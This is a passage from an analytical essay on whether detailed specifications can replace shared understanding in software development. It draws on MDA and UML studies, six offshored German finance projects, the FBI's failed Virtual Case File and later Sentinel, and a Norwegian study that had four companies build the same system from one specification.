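In *MDA and Offshore Development* (October 2003), Stefan Tilkov, a consultant whose company sold a code generator, described a long-standing customer that had been more or less forced to move some of its development abroad. The customer could generate nearly all of its server-side code, but its modelling tools were complex and unfamiliar to outsiders. To avoid training the offshore team in modelling, Tilkov advised the customer to keep that work at home and send the offshore firm generated skeleton code, which has a complete structure but some empty parts. He called this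 a specification "as close to code as you can get, because it is code".

The offshore programmers filled in the user interface and the business logic that was hard to express in UML. Tilkov reported that the arrangement seemed to work very well, but he had recommended it himself, and the customer had been using it for only three or four months. Skeleton code removes one kind of misunderstanding, since a compiler will reject code that doesn't fit the structure. It gives much less guidance about behaviour. A programmer can see from an empty function called "calculate interest" that the program must calculate interest, but not what it should do when a customer repays a loan early.

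An article in Computable, a Dutch trade magazine, describes the same division of labour with some irony. Tools generated working applications from models of their structure, but there was no clear standard for specifying business rules, so developers wrote the rules in Word documents and programmed them by hand. Companies preferred to have such labour-intensive work done in India. The offshore programmers therefore worked from prose documents on the part of the system that the models specified least precisely.

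The same page lists two objections to the practice. First, distance between the business and the developers adds a risk, because model-driven work is meant to bring them closer. Second, testing a generated application against its model mainly shows whether the generator works. To find out whether the business is getting what it needs, testers have to know what the client expects, which requires regular contact with the client.

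Diagrams may also communicate less than their supporters assumed. Heijstek, Thomas Kühne and Chaudron tested this on 47 students and professional developers in New Zealand and the Netherlands. Each participant saw four software designs, each presented on one sheet of text and one sheet with a UML diagram. The diagram contained more information than the text for two of the designs, and less for the other two. The researchers asked three questions about each design and filmed which sheet participants looked at.

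Participants answered about as accurately and as quickly whichever sheet had more information. Most were not native English speakers, and the more their first language differed from English, the worse they did, so the diagrams had not overcome the language barrier. Participants who relied mainly on diagrams were faster and rated diagrams as more effective, but they scored lower than those who relied on text. Nine of the 47 guessed at least one answer from a sheet that did not contain it, although the other sheet was on the same table, and only one of their ten guesses was right.

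The experiment tested whether people could find facts on two sheets of paper, which is much simpler than building a system. Participants also worked alone and could not ask for clarification. Wilson (2022), in *The Effect of Textual vs. Graphical Software Design Descriptions*, describes a later study of 240 students by Jolak and colleagues, who found that diagrams were better than text at encouraging active discussion and helping people recall details. The two results are consistent with each other and with the mortgage project, where the models gave people in two countries something to discuss. They offer little support for sending a diagram abroad as a substitute for discussion.

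### The manifesto and its critics

By 2004 the software industry was arguing openly about MDA. In May, *MDA Journal* published "An MDA Manifesto" by Grady Booch, James Rumbaugh and three colleagues at IBM (Frankel, 2004). Booch and Rumbaugh had each created one of the three design methods that merged to form UML, and IBM had recently paid $2.1 billion for Rational Software, which made modelling tools. The manifesto rests on three principles: models should use business concepts rather than computing concepts, tools should automate whatever does not need human ingenuity, and the industry should share open standards.

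Its authors criticised some of their allies for expecting an almost magical increase in power from models, and wrote that "Automation is not magic". They explained that a generator works because it makes assumptions about the kind of application it is producing. Someone using a screen-building tool can place a button without describing how buttons behave, because all buttons in that tool behave in much the same way.

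That explanation helps to answer an objection Dave Thomas, a software entrepreneur, raised the same year in *MDA*. He called the term "executable specification" an oxymoron, because a specification that could run would be the program, and one that could not must be a partial description of it. But a model can leave things out and still determine the result if the generator always fills the gaps the same way. The client then has to accept the generator's standard choices. The mortgage team found this out when its client needed a kind of navigation that the modelling rules had not allowed for.

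Thomas's practical objections were stronger. UML 2.0 did not define exactly what its diagrams mean when executed, which undermined the comparison with compilers. A generator also needs an accurate model of the platform it generates code for. Commercial platforms contained thousands of functions, many poorly documented, and a complete model of a platform would be obsolete at the vendor's next release. Some supporters of MDA replied that developers could deal with such details after generation. Thomas called this a nightmare for the developers, who would have to debug generated code in the hardest part of the system. The junior developers who left the mortgage project had faced a similar problem.

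The programmer and author Martin Fowler had heard similar promises in the 1980s from the makers of CASE tools, which also offered to produce software from diagrams. In *Model Driven Architecture*, Fowler (2004) accepted that drawing could beat typing for some tasks, such as laying out a database, but he was not convinced that drawing a program's behaviour was even as good as writing it in a modern language. The mortgage project partly supports him. Its class diagrams contained no behaviour, and programmers wrote some of the business logic by hand, although its designers did generate the flow between screens from activity diagrams. Birgitta Böckeler has since compared today's AI specification tools with model-driven development.

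### How developers used UML, and where generation lasted

Marian Petre of the Open University interviewed professional developers at 50 companies over two years about whether they used UML. *UML in Practice* (Petre, 2013) reports that 35 did not use it. Another 11 used it selectively, often for informal sketches that they threw away after use. Three generated code from it, and one drew the diagrams afterwards to satisfy managers or clients. None used UML throughout development in the way OMG had envisaged. Two came from companies that had once tried this, but it had not lasted beyond small groups at either company.

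Petre's sample was not random, so the proportions are only a rough guide. The explanations are more useful. One developer said UML rested on a bad assumption about programmers: "If they all do their own bit to the spec it will work". Another recalled clients who refused to sign off a UML specification because it was too detailed for them to understand. A third thought clients asked for UML because it "gives an illusion of accuracy".

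But one selective user found that UML diagrams helped people with limited English resolve ambiguities in international work. The developer was describing discussions, where others could immediately correct someone who misread a diagram, so this doesn't necessarily contradict Heijstek's experiment.

All three developers who generated code worked on embedded software, which runs inside a larger device, or on product lines, which are families of similar products. They recorded a design in UML only after it had stabilised, then generated the code from that. A letter in Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, describes a comparable success with two medical devices, one for handling samples and one for detecting cervical cancer by imaging. Both reached the market, and the letter's writer reported that the modelling tools were still in use. Telephone engineers had been doing something similar for longer.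 According to the manifesto, they developed a diagram language called SDL in the 1970s to specify communication protocols, and by the early 1990s some projects were also using it to implement them.

Such systems suit code generation because much of their behavior fits a state machine, a diagram of the conditions a system can be in and the events that move it between them. A telephone line may be idle, ringing or connected, and lifting the receiver has a definite effect in each case. Even Thomas agreed that generating code from state machines was relatively easy, and pointed out that tools had done it for years before MDA. A mortgage business has many more rules, and they differ between lenders.

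*The State of Practice in Model-Driven Engineering* (Whittle, Hutchinson and Rouncefield, 2014) found that the broader idea had survived in a more modest form. The researchers surveyed 450 practitioners and interviewed 22 more, most of whom viewed the approach favourably. Companies in banking, car making, printing and other industries used models, but rarely to generate whole systems. Those that succeeded had mostly designed small languages for narrow subjects they already understood, sometimes in as little as two weeks. Only two of the 22 interviewees claimed to use MDA itself. Productivity typically rose by 20 to 30 per cent, but training and reorganisation could easily cancel out the gain. The researchers had advertised the survey to people with experience of the approach, partly through OMG's website, so the figures don't show how common it was among developers in general.

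Whittle and colleagues found that projects were less likely to succeed when some team members understood the business and others understood the modelling than when the same people understood both. Sending a model to a contractor makes that separation hard to avoid. Numerous companies also told the researchers that they had cut back on offshoring because they could now use their models to generate the code they used to buy abroad.

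## Six projects a German financial firm sent to India

On the Dutch mortgage project, the model was precise but described the wrong business, so people still had to learn how this particular client worked. Offshore contracts seldom include the cost of that learning. When the client's own employees do the explaining, the contractor's invoice stays the same, so the project can look cheap while the client does more and more of the work.

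In *Explaining Variations in Client Extra Costs between Software Projects Offshored to India*, Dibbern, Winkler and Heinzl (2008) ask why some projects require much more of this effort than others. They cite earlier estimates that offshoring could save a client 20 to 50 per cent, but that about half of offshore projects saved nothing or cost more than before. These failures needed explaining because Indian programmers earned much less than German ones.

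### Instructing a contractor or teaching one

Business software requires knowledge of both the business and programming. Outsourcing splits that knowledge between two firms, which then have to combine it. The client can teach the contractor's programmers, who spend some weeks at the client's offices, learn how the business runs, and work out the detailed requirements themselves. Or the client's staff can write the requirements, and perhaps the software design, in enough detail that the programmers can follow them without understanding the business. Dibbern and colleagues call this knowledge substitution, a term they take from the management scholars Conner and Prahalad. The economist Harold Demsetz had earlier summarized the idea as "Direction substitutes for education".

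Suppose a bank gives companies a discount once they make more than a certain number of transfers a month. An analyst could teach the contractor by explaining what the discount is for, how the bank counts transfers and why it treats a group of companies as one customer, or instruct the contractor by writing a formula, a list of the transfers that count and a rule for adding accounts together. With those instructions, the programmer could write the billing code without knowing anything about banking. This saves effort, because most of what a programmer learns about one bank's discounts is useless to the next client.

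This is the economic case for detailed specifications, and it holds even if the strong form of the belief is false. A client can save a good deal by writing some instructions down and teaching the rest. If the strong form were true, the client wouldn't need to teach at all.

Dibbern and colleagues expected substitution to work badly where a job required much knowledge of the client's own processes and systems. Experienced staff have never put much of this knowledge into words, so they find it hard to write down. Naur had made a similar point about the understanding that programmers build up.

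### Four costs that no invoice showed

The client, which the researchers call FINANCE, was a large German financial services firm with several years' experience of outsourcing. Two of its senior managers helped choose six projects of similar size, all still running and all with Indian contractors. Three developed software and three maintained it. Five had fixed-price contracts. The sixth, CORPACCESS, had a time-and-materials contract, under which the client paid for the hours worked.

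The researchers conducted 27 interviews, most of them about two hours long, with people at FINANCE and at the contractors. They were looking for extra costs, which they defined as all the time, effort and resources that the client spent beyond its payments to the contractor. They found four kinds:

- specification and design: defining what the software must do and, in some cases, how to structure it
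- knowledge transfer: explaining the business and its systems until the contractor could apply the explanation
- control: checking the contractor's work and the way it was done
- coordination: dividing up the work and getting two teams to function as one

FINANCE had kept no consistent record of any of this. A business manager on one project said nobody counted the 14- to 16-hour days, and the manager of another said nobody had looked at the business case again after making it. The researchers therefore rated the costs from what people told them. Two researchers rated each project independently, and the third settled the two disagreements.

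| Project | Work | Client-specific knowledge needed | Knowledge transfer, specification and design | Coordination and control | Extra cost overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTEND | Rebuilding part of the current-account system | High | High | Low to medium | High |
| CORPORATEPAY | New billing system for corporate payments | High | Medium | High | High |
| INTERCHANGE | Maintaining an old payment platform | Medium to high | Medium to high | Medium | Medium to high |
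| SUBSIDPAY | Maintaining a customised payment package | Medium to high | Medium to high | Medium | Medium to high |
| CORPACCESS | Maintaining customer-access software | Medium | Low | Low | Low |
| WEBPORT | New financial web portal | Low to medium | Medium | Low to medium | Low to medium |

Extra costs rise with client-specific knowledge, though CORPACCESS departs slightly from the pattern. The two ratings are less independent than they look, because the researchers based both on the same interviews and had written down in advance what they expected to find. They had also chosen the projects to include both expensive and cheap ones. As a check, they counted remarks about extra costs per FINANCE interviewee. FRONTEND and CORPORATEPAY had the most, at 6.5 each, and CORPACCESS the fewest, at 3. But WEBPORT had 5.3 and INTERCHANGE 4.7, which reverses their order in the ratings. FINANCE's project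 managers agreed with the ratings when they saw them.

Six projects at one firm can't establish how large the effect is. The researchers also didn't compare them with work that FINANCE kept in-house, so its own programmers might have found FRONTEND nearly as hard. But other firms seem to have had the same problem. In the introduction to a survey of Danish and Swedish companies, Larsen cites the FINANCE study as one of several that found substantial "hidden costs" in moving work abroad.

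### Thirty years of rules

FRONTEND was part of FINANCE's effort to replace its current-account system, its largest and most important system. The firm wanted to merge two old systems into one that would be easier to maintain and depend less on a few key people. Programmers had built the old systems specially for FINANCE over almost 30 years, and the code contained business rules that the business unit no longer knew about. The documentation was enormous but still had gaps.

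Knowledge substitution depends on the client having the knowledge. Before anyone could specify a forgotten rule, someone had to find it in the old code, and the code would show only what the system did. If the system waived a fee for accounts opened before a certain date, for example, someone would have to find out whether the bank still owed customers the waiver or had never removed an old promotion. FINANCE also wanted functions that neither old system had, so the requirements for those could not come from the code.

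Managers had expected the Indian programmers to learn the business by analysing the old program with their own tools. The project manager reported that this did not work and that the programmers depended heavily on FINANCE's help. The manager brought in two German consultants who had worked with FINANCE before, and they were very useful in explaining the old system and specifying the new one.

FINANCE's employees then took over tasks that the contract had given to the contractor. They wrote more of the requirements than planned, did some of the software design, and flew to India to help run the tests. They even built their own technical implementation, which nobody had required, to judge whether the contractor's solution was right, because they had no complete specification to check it against.

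The business case assumed that the contractor would do 60 per cent of the work, but a business manager said that it did 30 per cent and FINANCE did 70. If the total amount of work stayed the same, FINANCE did three-quarters more than planned, and a fixed price does not fall when the client takes work back. These are one manager's round figures, but other people on the project described the same shift.

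Staff turnover, a common complaint about offshore work, doesn't explain what happened. The contractor's project manager put its attrition at 7 to 8 per cent, against an Indian average of about 30, and a FINANCE team member reported always dealing with the same people and seeing them improve. The contractor had also worked for FINANCE before, though on very different projects, but its team still needed a great deal of teaching.

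### Who should write the specification

CORPORATEPAY was to bill corporate customers under flexible terms such as rebates. FINANCE left the functional specifications to the contractor, but when its own staff inspected them at the end of one phase, they found a lot of gaps. FINANCE then took back control of everything except the programming. The project manager needed three more people to coordinate the work and said this could easily add €600,000 to the cost. Because the requirements had to be very precise, the manager explained, "in the end, we have done most of the work."

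INTERCHANGE comes closest to a test of knowledge substitution. Four outside consultants wrote detailed specifications for the old payment platform while the Indian team was taking it over. FINANCE's staff therefore had little left to specify, but they still spent a lot of effort on knowledge transfer. The project manager's German colleagues complained of having to repeat things "one hundred times". The manager estimated that about 60 per cent of the necessary knowledge was on paper and the rest was in people's heads.

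That counts against the strong form, but not decisively. INTERCHANGE lost many of its Indian staff, partly because the contractor encouraged people to move between projects to gain experience. Newcomers need to be told things their predecessors already knew, so some of the hundred repetitions may have been for them. But a good specification should help most when staff change, because it remains after people leave.

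### Projects that needed less explaining

WEBPORT was a website where corporate customers could look up information about capital-market products. A German firm analysed the requirements, and an Indian firm did the design, coding and testing. The programmers had to know roughly what data the site displayed, but a member of the Indian firm said nobody expected them to understand how the rates were calculated. Someone else's system calculated the rates, and the portal only displayed them.

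Knowledge substitution should work for this kind of job, and FINANCE did spend less extra effort on it. It still had to add a storyboard to its specifications, because the programmers either asked no questions or asked questions that showed they had misunderstood what a page was for. The software was also worse than FINANCE had expected. FINANCE's project manager was astonished at having to track the plan personally, given that the contractor held the highest available certificate for its development process.

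CORPACCESS cost even less and was the only one of the six projects without quality problems. Much of the work was technical upgrades, such as moving to a new version of a database or operating system, and most of the process flows could be documented. But it required more knowledge of FINANCE than WEBPORT did. The contractor's project leader had come from an earlier FINANCE project and already knew how the firm's applications depended on one another, and a colleague knew the interfaces. FINANCE had already paid for them to learn this, so it didn't have to teach them again.

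CORPACCESS had easier work, a team that knew the client, and a contract that paid by the hour. Because only one project combined these, it is unclear how much each mattered. Dibbern and colleagues plausibly emphasise the team's experience. If they are right, the low cost is poor evidence for the value of detailed instructions, because these programmers needed fewer of them.

### Bad faith or lack of understanding

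Transaction cost economics, a theory about when firms should buy a service or do the work themselves, offers a different explanation for the extra costs. No contract can cover everything, and some suppliers will exploit the gaps. A supplier has little reason to train staff in systems specific to one client, because it can't use that training elsewhere. It may also send fewer or less skilled people than it promised, so the client has to pay for monitoring.

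The rival explanation is that the client has to check the work because honest programmers misunderstand the business. Both theories predict high control costs on a project like CORPORATEPAY, so the ratings alone aren't enough to tell which is right. The difference matters when drafting a contract, because tighter clauses and penalties may restrain a supplier that is cutting corners but won't help programmers who are trying hard and don't know what a rebate is meant to achieve.

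Dibbern and colleagues mostly favour the second explanation. FINANCE's staff described the Indian teams as highly motivated, even on the two most demanding projects, and traced the faults to a poor grasp of the requirements and the business behind them. The researchers make an exception for staffing. Clients complained that many team members had come straight from university and that people left or moved to other work. On SUBSIDPAY, the contractor sent experienced specialists at first, then replaced them with less experienced local staff. The researchers accept that a supplier who knew of such plans before signing and kept quiet was behaving opportunistically.

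That exception may be larger than the researchers allow. Under a fixed price, a contractor earns more by assigning lower-paid people, who tend not to understand the client yet. To the client, a shortage of knowledge would look much like a decision to save on salaries. The contractors' representatives were also more guarded in interviews than FINANCE's people. The best evidence for the researchers' view is FRONTEND, where costs were high even though the team stayed.

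FINANCE's employees offered culture as an explanation. Several said that Indian colleagues deferred to hierarchy, said yes too readily and carried out specifications without questioning them. Dibbern and colleagues largely accept this, but note that the researchers who selected and analysed the data were German or had studied in Germany. A contractor's representative on CORPORATEPAY disagreed: "Culture is not a problem, never." The contracts may also account for some of the behaviour, because a buyer who believes in the strong form asks programmers to build exactly what the document describes without objecting.

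### Reputation where the contract runs out

If documents settled exactly what each side owed, a supplier's reputation would matter less in a dispute. *Reputation Effects and the Limits of Contracting* (Banerjee and Duflo, 2000) uses data on 230 projects by 125 Indian firms that wrote customised software. Both the original contracts and the results of later renegotiation varied with firm characteristics that plausibly reflect reputation, even after controls for differences between projects, clients and firms.

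Olken (2008) explains the reasoning to MIT students in *Firms and Contracts Lecture 1*. Nobody knows how difficult custom software will be to build until work has begun. When it runs late, the client and the programmers can blame each other, so the contract protects neither of them well. A fixed price puts all the risk of overruns on the supplier and tempts the client to misbehave. Suppliers would therefore rather charge for time and materials, but a client will agree only if it trusts them not to run up the bill. The model predicts time-and-materials contracts for older firms, for repeat business and for work done for a parent company.

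Profit may be another, simpler motive for suppliers. According to *On Vendor Preferences for Contract Types in Offshore Software Projects*, earlier research found that offshore contractors make higher profits on average from time-and-materials work.

Banerjee and Duflo got their information from chief executives, senior staff and project managers at the software firms, so the clients' side of these disputes is missing. Their results still suggest a way to interpret CORPACCESS. A client may agree to pay by the hour because it already trusts the people involved. The form of contract would then be a sign of a good relationship and might do little to create one, so a buyer who used the same contract with an unfamiliar contractor might not get the same results.

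### Finding out what the other side has understood

FINANCE's managers discovered that explaining something clearly did not tell them whether anyone had understood it. On FRONTEND, the project manager found that many presentations were one-way, and started making the listeners explain the material back. On SUBSIDPAY, the Indian team worked on a document for a long time before FINANCE saw that the work had gone in a completely different direction, so FINANCE asked to see partial results earlier. Both changes let managers check what people had understood, which they couldn't do with a specification alone.

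Other researchers looked at this exchange more closely, in a case study of a project split between onsite and offshore staff at one of India's largest contractors. They found that staff did three things when a task was unclear or new, or when some of them knew much more than others. Staff gave sense by explaining how they understood the task, demanded sense by asking others to explain, and broke sense by challenging an understanding that somebody already had. For example, a programmer might assume that every account belongs to one company until a colleague points out an account that two companies share. The researchers argued that explaining, questioning and challenging together help a team reach an understanding that none of its members had at the start.

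One case can't show how often that happens, but it shows what knowledge substitution leaves out. A specification can explain what is wanted, but a reader who doesn't realize that an assumption is mistaken has no reason to ask about it. Someone else has to notice the assumption and challenge it, and people may need time before they are willing to do that. A FINANCE team member on CORPORATEPAY reported that the two sides had come to trust each other and that the contractor's staff now raised problems themselves.

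## The FBI's Virtual Case File and its requirements document

Distance made it harder for FINANCE to find out what its contractors had understood. The FBI did not face that obstacle with its Virtual Case File, a system for managing investigations, because the programmers worked just outside Washington. For six months in 2002, FBI agents met with the contractor's engineers and told them what the software should do. These meetings led to a requirements document of more than 800 pages, but the FBI never put the resulting program into general use.

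### A new front end becomes a new system

The FBI kept its case records in Automated Case Support, a 1995 system that used 1970s database technology. Agents had to go through 12 screens to upload one document, and some avoided the system altogether. In June 2001 the FBI hired Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), a large government contractor, to put a web interface on this system and four other programs. The contract reimbursed SAIC's costs and added a fee for good performance.

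After the attacks of September 11, FBI officials decided that a better interface to an obsolete system would not be enough. In December 2001 they told SAIC to stop work on the interface and replace the whole system with one in which agents could write, approve and share case files electronically. They also moved the first delivery forward from June 2004 to December 2003. The whole bureau was to log off the old system one Friday and log on to the new one the following Monday, with no way to return to the old one.

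### How agents and engineers wrote 800 pages

Larry Depew, an agent who had written his own case database but had never managed a software project, led the FBI's side. He and his team of seven agents brought in experts from across the bureau. In two-week sessions with SAIC's engineers, they charted on whiteboards how agents worked and how they wanted to work. After each session, the agents had two weeks to comment on SAIC's notes and flow charts and prepare for the next one. Depew recalled working 14 hours a day, seven days a week. FINANCE never counted this kind of client effort. The two sides agreed on baseline requirements in November 2002.

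Goldstein reported the requirements document's length, 800 pages, in *Who Killed the Virtual Case File?*, a 2005 investigation in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. Royce would have expected over 1,000 pages for $5 million worth of software, so by his standard the document was short for a system budgeted at more than $100 million.

The kind of detail in the document struck Matthew Patton, a security engineer at SAIC. He told Goldstein that one entry called for a page with an e-mail button, and that others dealt with the colour of a button, the logo on the front page or the contents of the left-hand side. Patton was speaking from memory and had reason to be bitter, having left after only three months on the project when the FBI refused him a security clearance over complaints he had posted online. But Sherry Higgins, the FBI manager who reported him for the posts, largely agreed with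 him about the document. She recalled agents bringing their own page designs to meetings, and described the bureau's attitude to contractors as "We're going to tell you how to do it."

### Four hundred change requests

To meet the new deadline, SAIC divided its programmers into eight teams that worked on different parts of the system at the same time. Besides working from the requirements document, the teams showed agents each piece as it began to work, and the agents suggested changes. Rick Reynolds, an SAIC vice president, said that agents would look at the result and say, "That isn't what I meant." SAIC logged about 400 change requests between December 2002 and December 2003.

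Some requests only involved moving a button, but others required far more work than they would have on a smaller project. When the teams had finished about a quarter of the system, the FBI asked for "page crumbs" on every screen, a trail of links showing how the user had got there. One team worked out a model, the other teams rebuilt their finished screens to match, and the schedule slipped again.

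SAIC said it had set its price assuming only minor changes after November 2002. But the FBI was reimbursing SAIC's costs, so the company had less reason to refuse a change than a supplier with a fixed price. Arnold Punaro, another SAIC executive, told senators that the company had "clearly failed" to make the FBI understand the cumulative effect of the changes. His statement is in the Senate Appropriations Committee's hearing record, *Federal Bureau of Investigation's Information Technology Modernization Program, Trilogy* (2005).

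FBI officials denied that they had changed the requirements. According to *Federal Bureau of Investigation's Implementation of Virtual Case File* (2005), they told investigators for the House Appropriations Committee that they had only offered "useful clarifications" of what the requirements meant. Both sides may have been sincere. When a requirement allows two readings, an agent who clarifies which one was meant forces a programmer who has already built the other to start again.

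The number of formal contract amendments, which critics often cited, is a poor measure of the problem. House investigators counted 37, but an official told them that only six or seven had significantly affected the scope, deliverables or schedule. Some officials thought the changes that FBI staff had agreed on with SAIC without the contracting officer's knowledge were more damaging.

### Delivery and arbitration

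SAIC delivered some 700,000 lines of code in December 2003, and the parties immediately disagreed about what it had delivered. One contract amendment required a system ready for use that month. A later amendment left the number of years of work "to be determined". SAIC therefore maintained that it had sent an evaluation copy. FEDSIM, the federal office that managed the contract for the FBI, called the later wording an administrative error and insisted on a finished product.

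The FBI rejected the delivery and listed 17 deficiencies. Users could not find people by specialty and job title, for example, and a label read "State" where the FBI wanted "State/Province/Territory". SAIC replied that some of these were new requirements. In March 2004 an arbitration broke the 17 deficiencies into smaller issues and decided which were faults and which were changes. The published counts differ slightly:

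| Source | Issues | Changes by the FBI | Faults by SAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldstein | 59 | 19 | 40 |
| House Appropriations Committee | 65 | 20 | 45 |

Either way, the FBI was responsible for about a third of the issues and SAIC for two-thirds. This is the closest thing to a measure of blame, but it is rough. A wrong label counts the same as a missing search function, and the House investigators describe FEDSIM, which was acting for the FBI, as the arbitrator.

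Fixing the 17 deficiencies did not make the system usable. *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Management of the Trilogy Information Technology Modernization* (2005), by the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, reports FBI staff as saying that SAIC had corrected them all by 7 March 2004 but that significant work remained on security and records management. The FBI then made up several investigations and tried to take each one through the system from opening to closing. These tests revealed about 400 more problems, separate from the 400 change requests. SAIC offered to finish the system in another year for another $56 million. The FBI refused and cancelled the project in March 2005.

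Robert Mueller, the FBI's director, told the Senate Appropriations Committee that of the $170 million committed to the project, $53.3 million had bought reusable equipment and services and $12.2 million had not been spent. The other $104.5 million was lost.

### What went wrong

Goldstein and Patton thought the document was too detailed and should have specified only what the system had to do, leaving SAIC to decide how. The House investigators, by contrast, concluded that the requirements were "not sufficiently detailed", and one FBI official called them "abstract". The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit engineering organisation that reviewed the system for the FBI, found the requirements and design documents "incomplete, imprecise". Punaro objected that Aerospace had examined unfinished software and had criticised the documents' wording more than their substance.

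These complaints are compatible, because a document can describe a screen exactly and still be vague about the software behind it. The e-mail button is an example. The FBI already used a commercial e-mail program, yet Patton said that at least one SAIC team was writing something similar from scratch. A sentence on whether to reuse the existing program would have been more useful than any amount of detail about the button.

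Auditors put more weight on the FBI's lack of an enterprise architecture, a description of how an organisation works, which systems it uses and how it plans to change them. Without one, FBI staff had to work out what their existing systems did before they could say what the new system should do. Randolph Hite of the General Accounting Office, which had been urging the FBI to produce an architecture, believed that having one would have made the requirements problems far less likely.

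The software also lacked a consistent design. Punaro admitted that SAIC, in its hurry, had not enforced common coding standards across the eight teams, and some parts of the program handled data differently from others. Engineers the FBI brought in early in 2004 found 37 basic design flaws. Nobody reading descriptions of screens would have noticed that one server's backup sat directly beneath it, where a spilled can of soda could have destroyed both.

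The attacks of September 2001 led the FBI to abandon its original plan, but that happened before agents and engineers started writing the requirements document. The attacks can't by themselves explain why agents rejected in 2003 what they had agreed to in November 2002. Their main effect was probably haste. Mueller told senators that pushing so hard for new technology had backfired. The FBI was also redesigning its procedures while specifying software to support them, and its growing intelligence work needed functions the design didn't include.

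Weak management is the best-supported explanation, since both sides admitted to it. The Inspector General counted 15 key managers on the wider modernisation programme in about three years, including five permanent or acting chief information officers. FBI officials declined to write formal criteria for accepting the software, and one described the bureau's attitude as "I'll know it when I see it." SAIC considered the all-at-once switchover risky but never took its concerns to Mueller.

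The type of contract is harder to blame. The Inspector General thought the cost-reimbursement contract had put the FBI at a serious disadvantage because it set no firm milestones or penalties. But most officials who spoke to the House investigators considered it the right choice for software with uncertain requirements, provided the client managed it firmly. One Justice Department official suggested that the FBI could have switched to a fixed price in November 2002, once it had a baseline. But 400 change requests followed, and under a fixed price each might have led to a dispute about money.

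A better document could still have helped. If the made-up investigations that exposed so many problems in 2004 had been written in 2002, as tests that the finished system had to pass, they would have given the eight teams a common target and left less to arbitrate. But they would not have made SAIC's programmers follow the requirements they already had, and most of the disputed issues were failures to do so. The agents also could not have written down preferences they discovered only when they saw the screens, which is the lack of foresight Swartout and Balzer had described.

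### A small version with fixed requirements

The FBI did get one part of the system built to a stable specification. In mid-2004 it asked SAIC to build only the electronic approval of documents, about a tenth of the original system. An SAIC executive, quoted in Route Fifty's *SAIC says FBI should deploy its case management system* (2005), said that long discussions had removed any misunderstandings and produced a requirements document that would not change before December. SAIC delivered on time, and both sides agreed that it had supplied everything the FBI requested. Clear requirements were only part of the reason, because both sides had also assigned their best people. The FBI spent about $17 million on the trial.

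Several hundred employees, mostly in New Orleans, then tried the software for about three months. According to the House Appropriations Committee's investigators, about 70 per cent of users saw more deficiencies than benefits. Although the program met its specification, Goldstein explains that many users were dissatisfied because it gave people more work. An agent could now send a form to a supervisor electronically, but the FBI's rules still required a paper record, so somebody also had to print the form, route it, get it signed and file it.

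The project's manager said the trial was never meant to improve productivity, and the FBI did learn that it needed to introduce electronic records and electronic approval together. It could have learned that more cheaply, perhaps by asking a few agents to follow one form from beginning to end.

### Sentinel

The Justice Department's Inspector General advised the FBI to freeze the critical requirements for its next attempt before signing a contract, and to make sure the contractor fully understood them. In March 2006 the FBI hired Lockheed Martin to build the replacement, Sentinel, in four phases. The Inspector General's *Sentinel Audit II* (2006) puts the contract at $305 million, with an estimated $120 million more for the FBI's own programme office and supporting contractors.

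Sentinel fell behind schedule even though the work was divided into phases. It was originally due in December 2009. A month before that date, FCW's *FBI pushes back completion date for Sentinel file system* (2009) reported that completion had slipped to September 2010 and that the cost stood at $451 million. In 2010 the FBI took over direct management from Lockheed Martin. It also adopted agile development, in which a team builds software in short cycles and adjusts its plans after each one.

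Sentinel went live for 30,000 users on 1 July 2012. A Federal News Radio story, reposted on LittleSis as *Sentinel Program, FBI*, calls it a rare success for a large government system, though almost three years late. In 2005, Ken Orr, a systems architect who had advised Mueller, had rated the project's chances of success as very low and guessed that the complete system would not be running until 2010 or 2011.

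The Inspector General's *Audit of the Status of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Sentinel Program* (2014) found that most FBI employees were using Sentinel routinely and that those surveyed reported a positive effect on their work overall. It also found "a few areas of concern", including search. According to Wikipedia's *Sentinel (FBI)*, only 42 per cent of the employees surveyed said that they often found the results they needed. That is a serious weakness, because the FBI had wanted a new system largely so that agents could find information in one another's cases.

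Sentinel's short cycles and the Virtual Case File's requirements document do not fully explain why one project succeeded and the other failed. SAIC had also built its software piece by piece and shown each piece to agents, though they sometimes had only two days to review a batch of code, and Higgins said that the next version might ignore their comments. By 2010 the FBI also had modern computers, a working network and several years of Lockheed Martin's work to build on, all of which it had lacked in 2002. Taking over the management may have helped mainly because the people who learned that something needed changing could now decide what to drop in exchange, without first settling with a contractor whether it counted as a change.

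## One specification given to four companies

The FBI's two case management projects differed in too many ways to show how much the requirements document mattered. A fairer test is to give several contractors the same document at the same time. Few clients will pay for one program four times, but the Simula Research Laboratory in Norway did. Its software engineering department needed a web application to track its studies, and its researchers wanted to see how much the result would depend on who built it. Anda, Sjøberg and Mockus reported the results in *Variability and Reproducibility in Software Engineering* (2009).

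### Thirty-five prices for eleven pages

Three people who had no other direct part in the project wrote an 11-page specification. They described in detail what the system had to do and asked for a user interface like that of Simula's existing web system. They wrote much less about how reliable and easy to modify the program should be. Simula sent the document to 81 consultancies operating in Norway, and 35 of them bid, all at a firm price. The companies considered the requirements well specified.

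Their prices still varied widely. To compare this spread with the spread in schedules and defects, the researchers needed a measure that did not depend on the units. They measured reproducibility by dividing the mean by the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical value lies from the mean. The result is higher when the values are more alike. They labelled results below 2.5 "low", from 2.5 up to 7 "medium", and 7 or more "high". They set these limits partly by looking at their own results, so the numbers are more informative than the labels.

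The 35 prices scored about 1.5. In another study, where 30 companies from Eastern Europe and Asia bid for software work, prices scored 1.6. Tenders for Norwegian road projects of similar value scored more than three times as high. Specifications may not explain all of the difference, since a software company might bid low just to enter a new market.

*An empirical study of software project bidding* (Jørgensen and Carelius, 2004) reports that 17 of the 35 companies had already given a rough price based on a brief, incomplete description. The final bids of these 17 companies varied less than those of the others, perhaps because they had spent longer thinking about the job.

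### Building the same system four times

The researchers ruled out bidders that were too small, gave too little detail about their design or schedule, or planned to adapt an existing publishing system. From the remaining eight, they chose four with prices as far apart as possible. Each company supplied a project manager and two developers with about three years' experience. All four used Java and the same database software, and communicated with Simula by e-mail and an issue tracker. Simula paid them €130,000 in total.

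| Company | Price | Days to delivery | Reliability | Usability score | Maintainability, as rated in 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | Lowest | 79 | Poor | 84 | Poor |
| A | Second lowest | Over 81 | Good | 113 | Good |
| B | Second highest | Over 81 | Good | 86 | Poor |
| D | Highest | 65 | Fair | 117 | Good |

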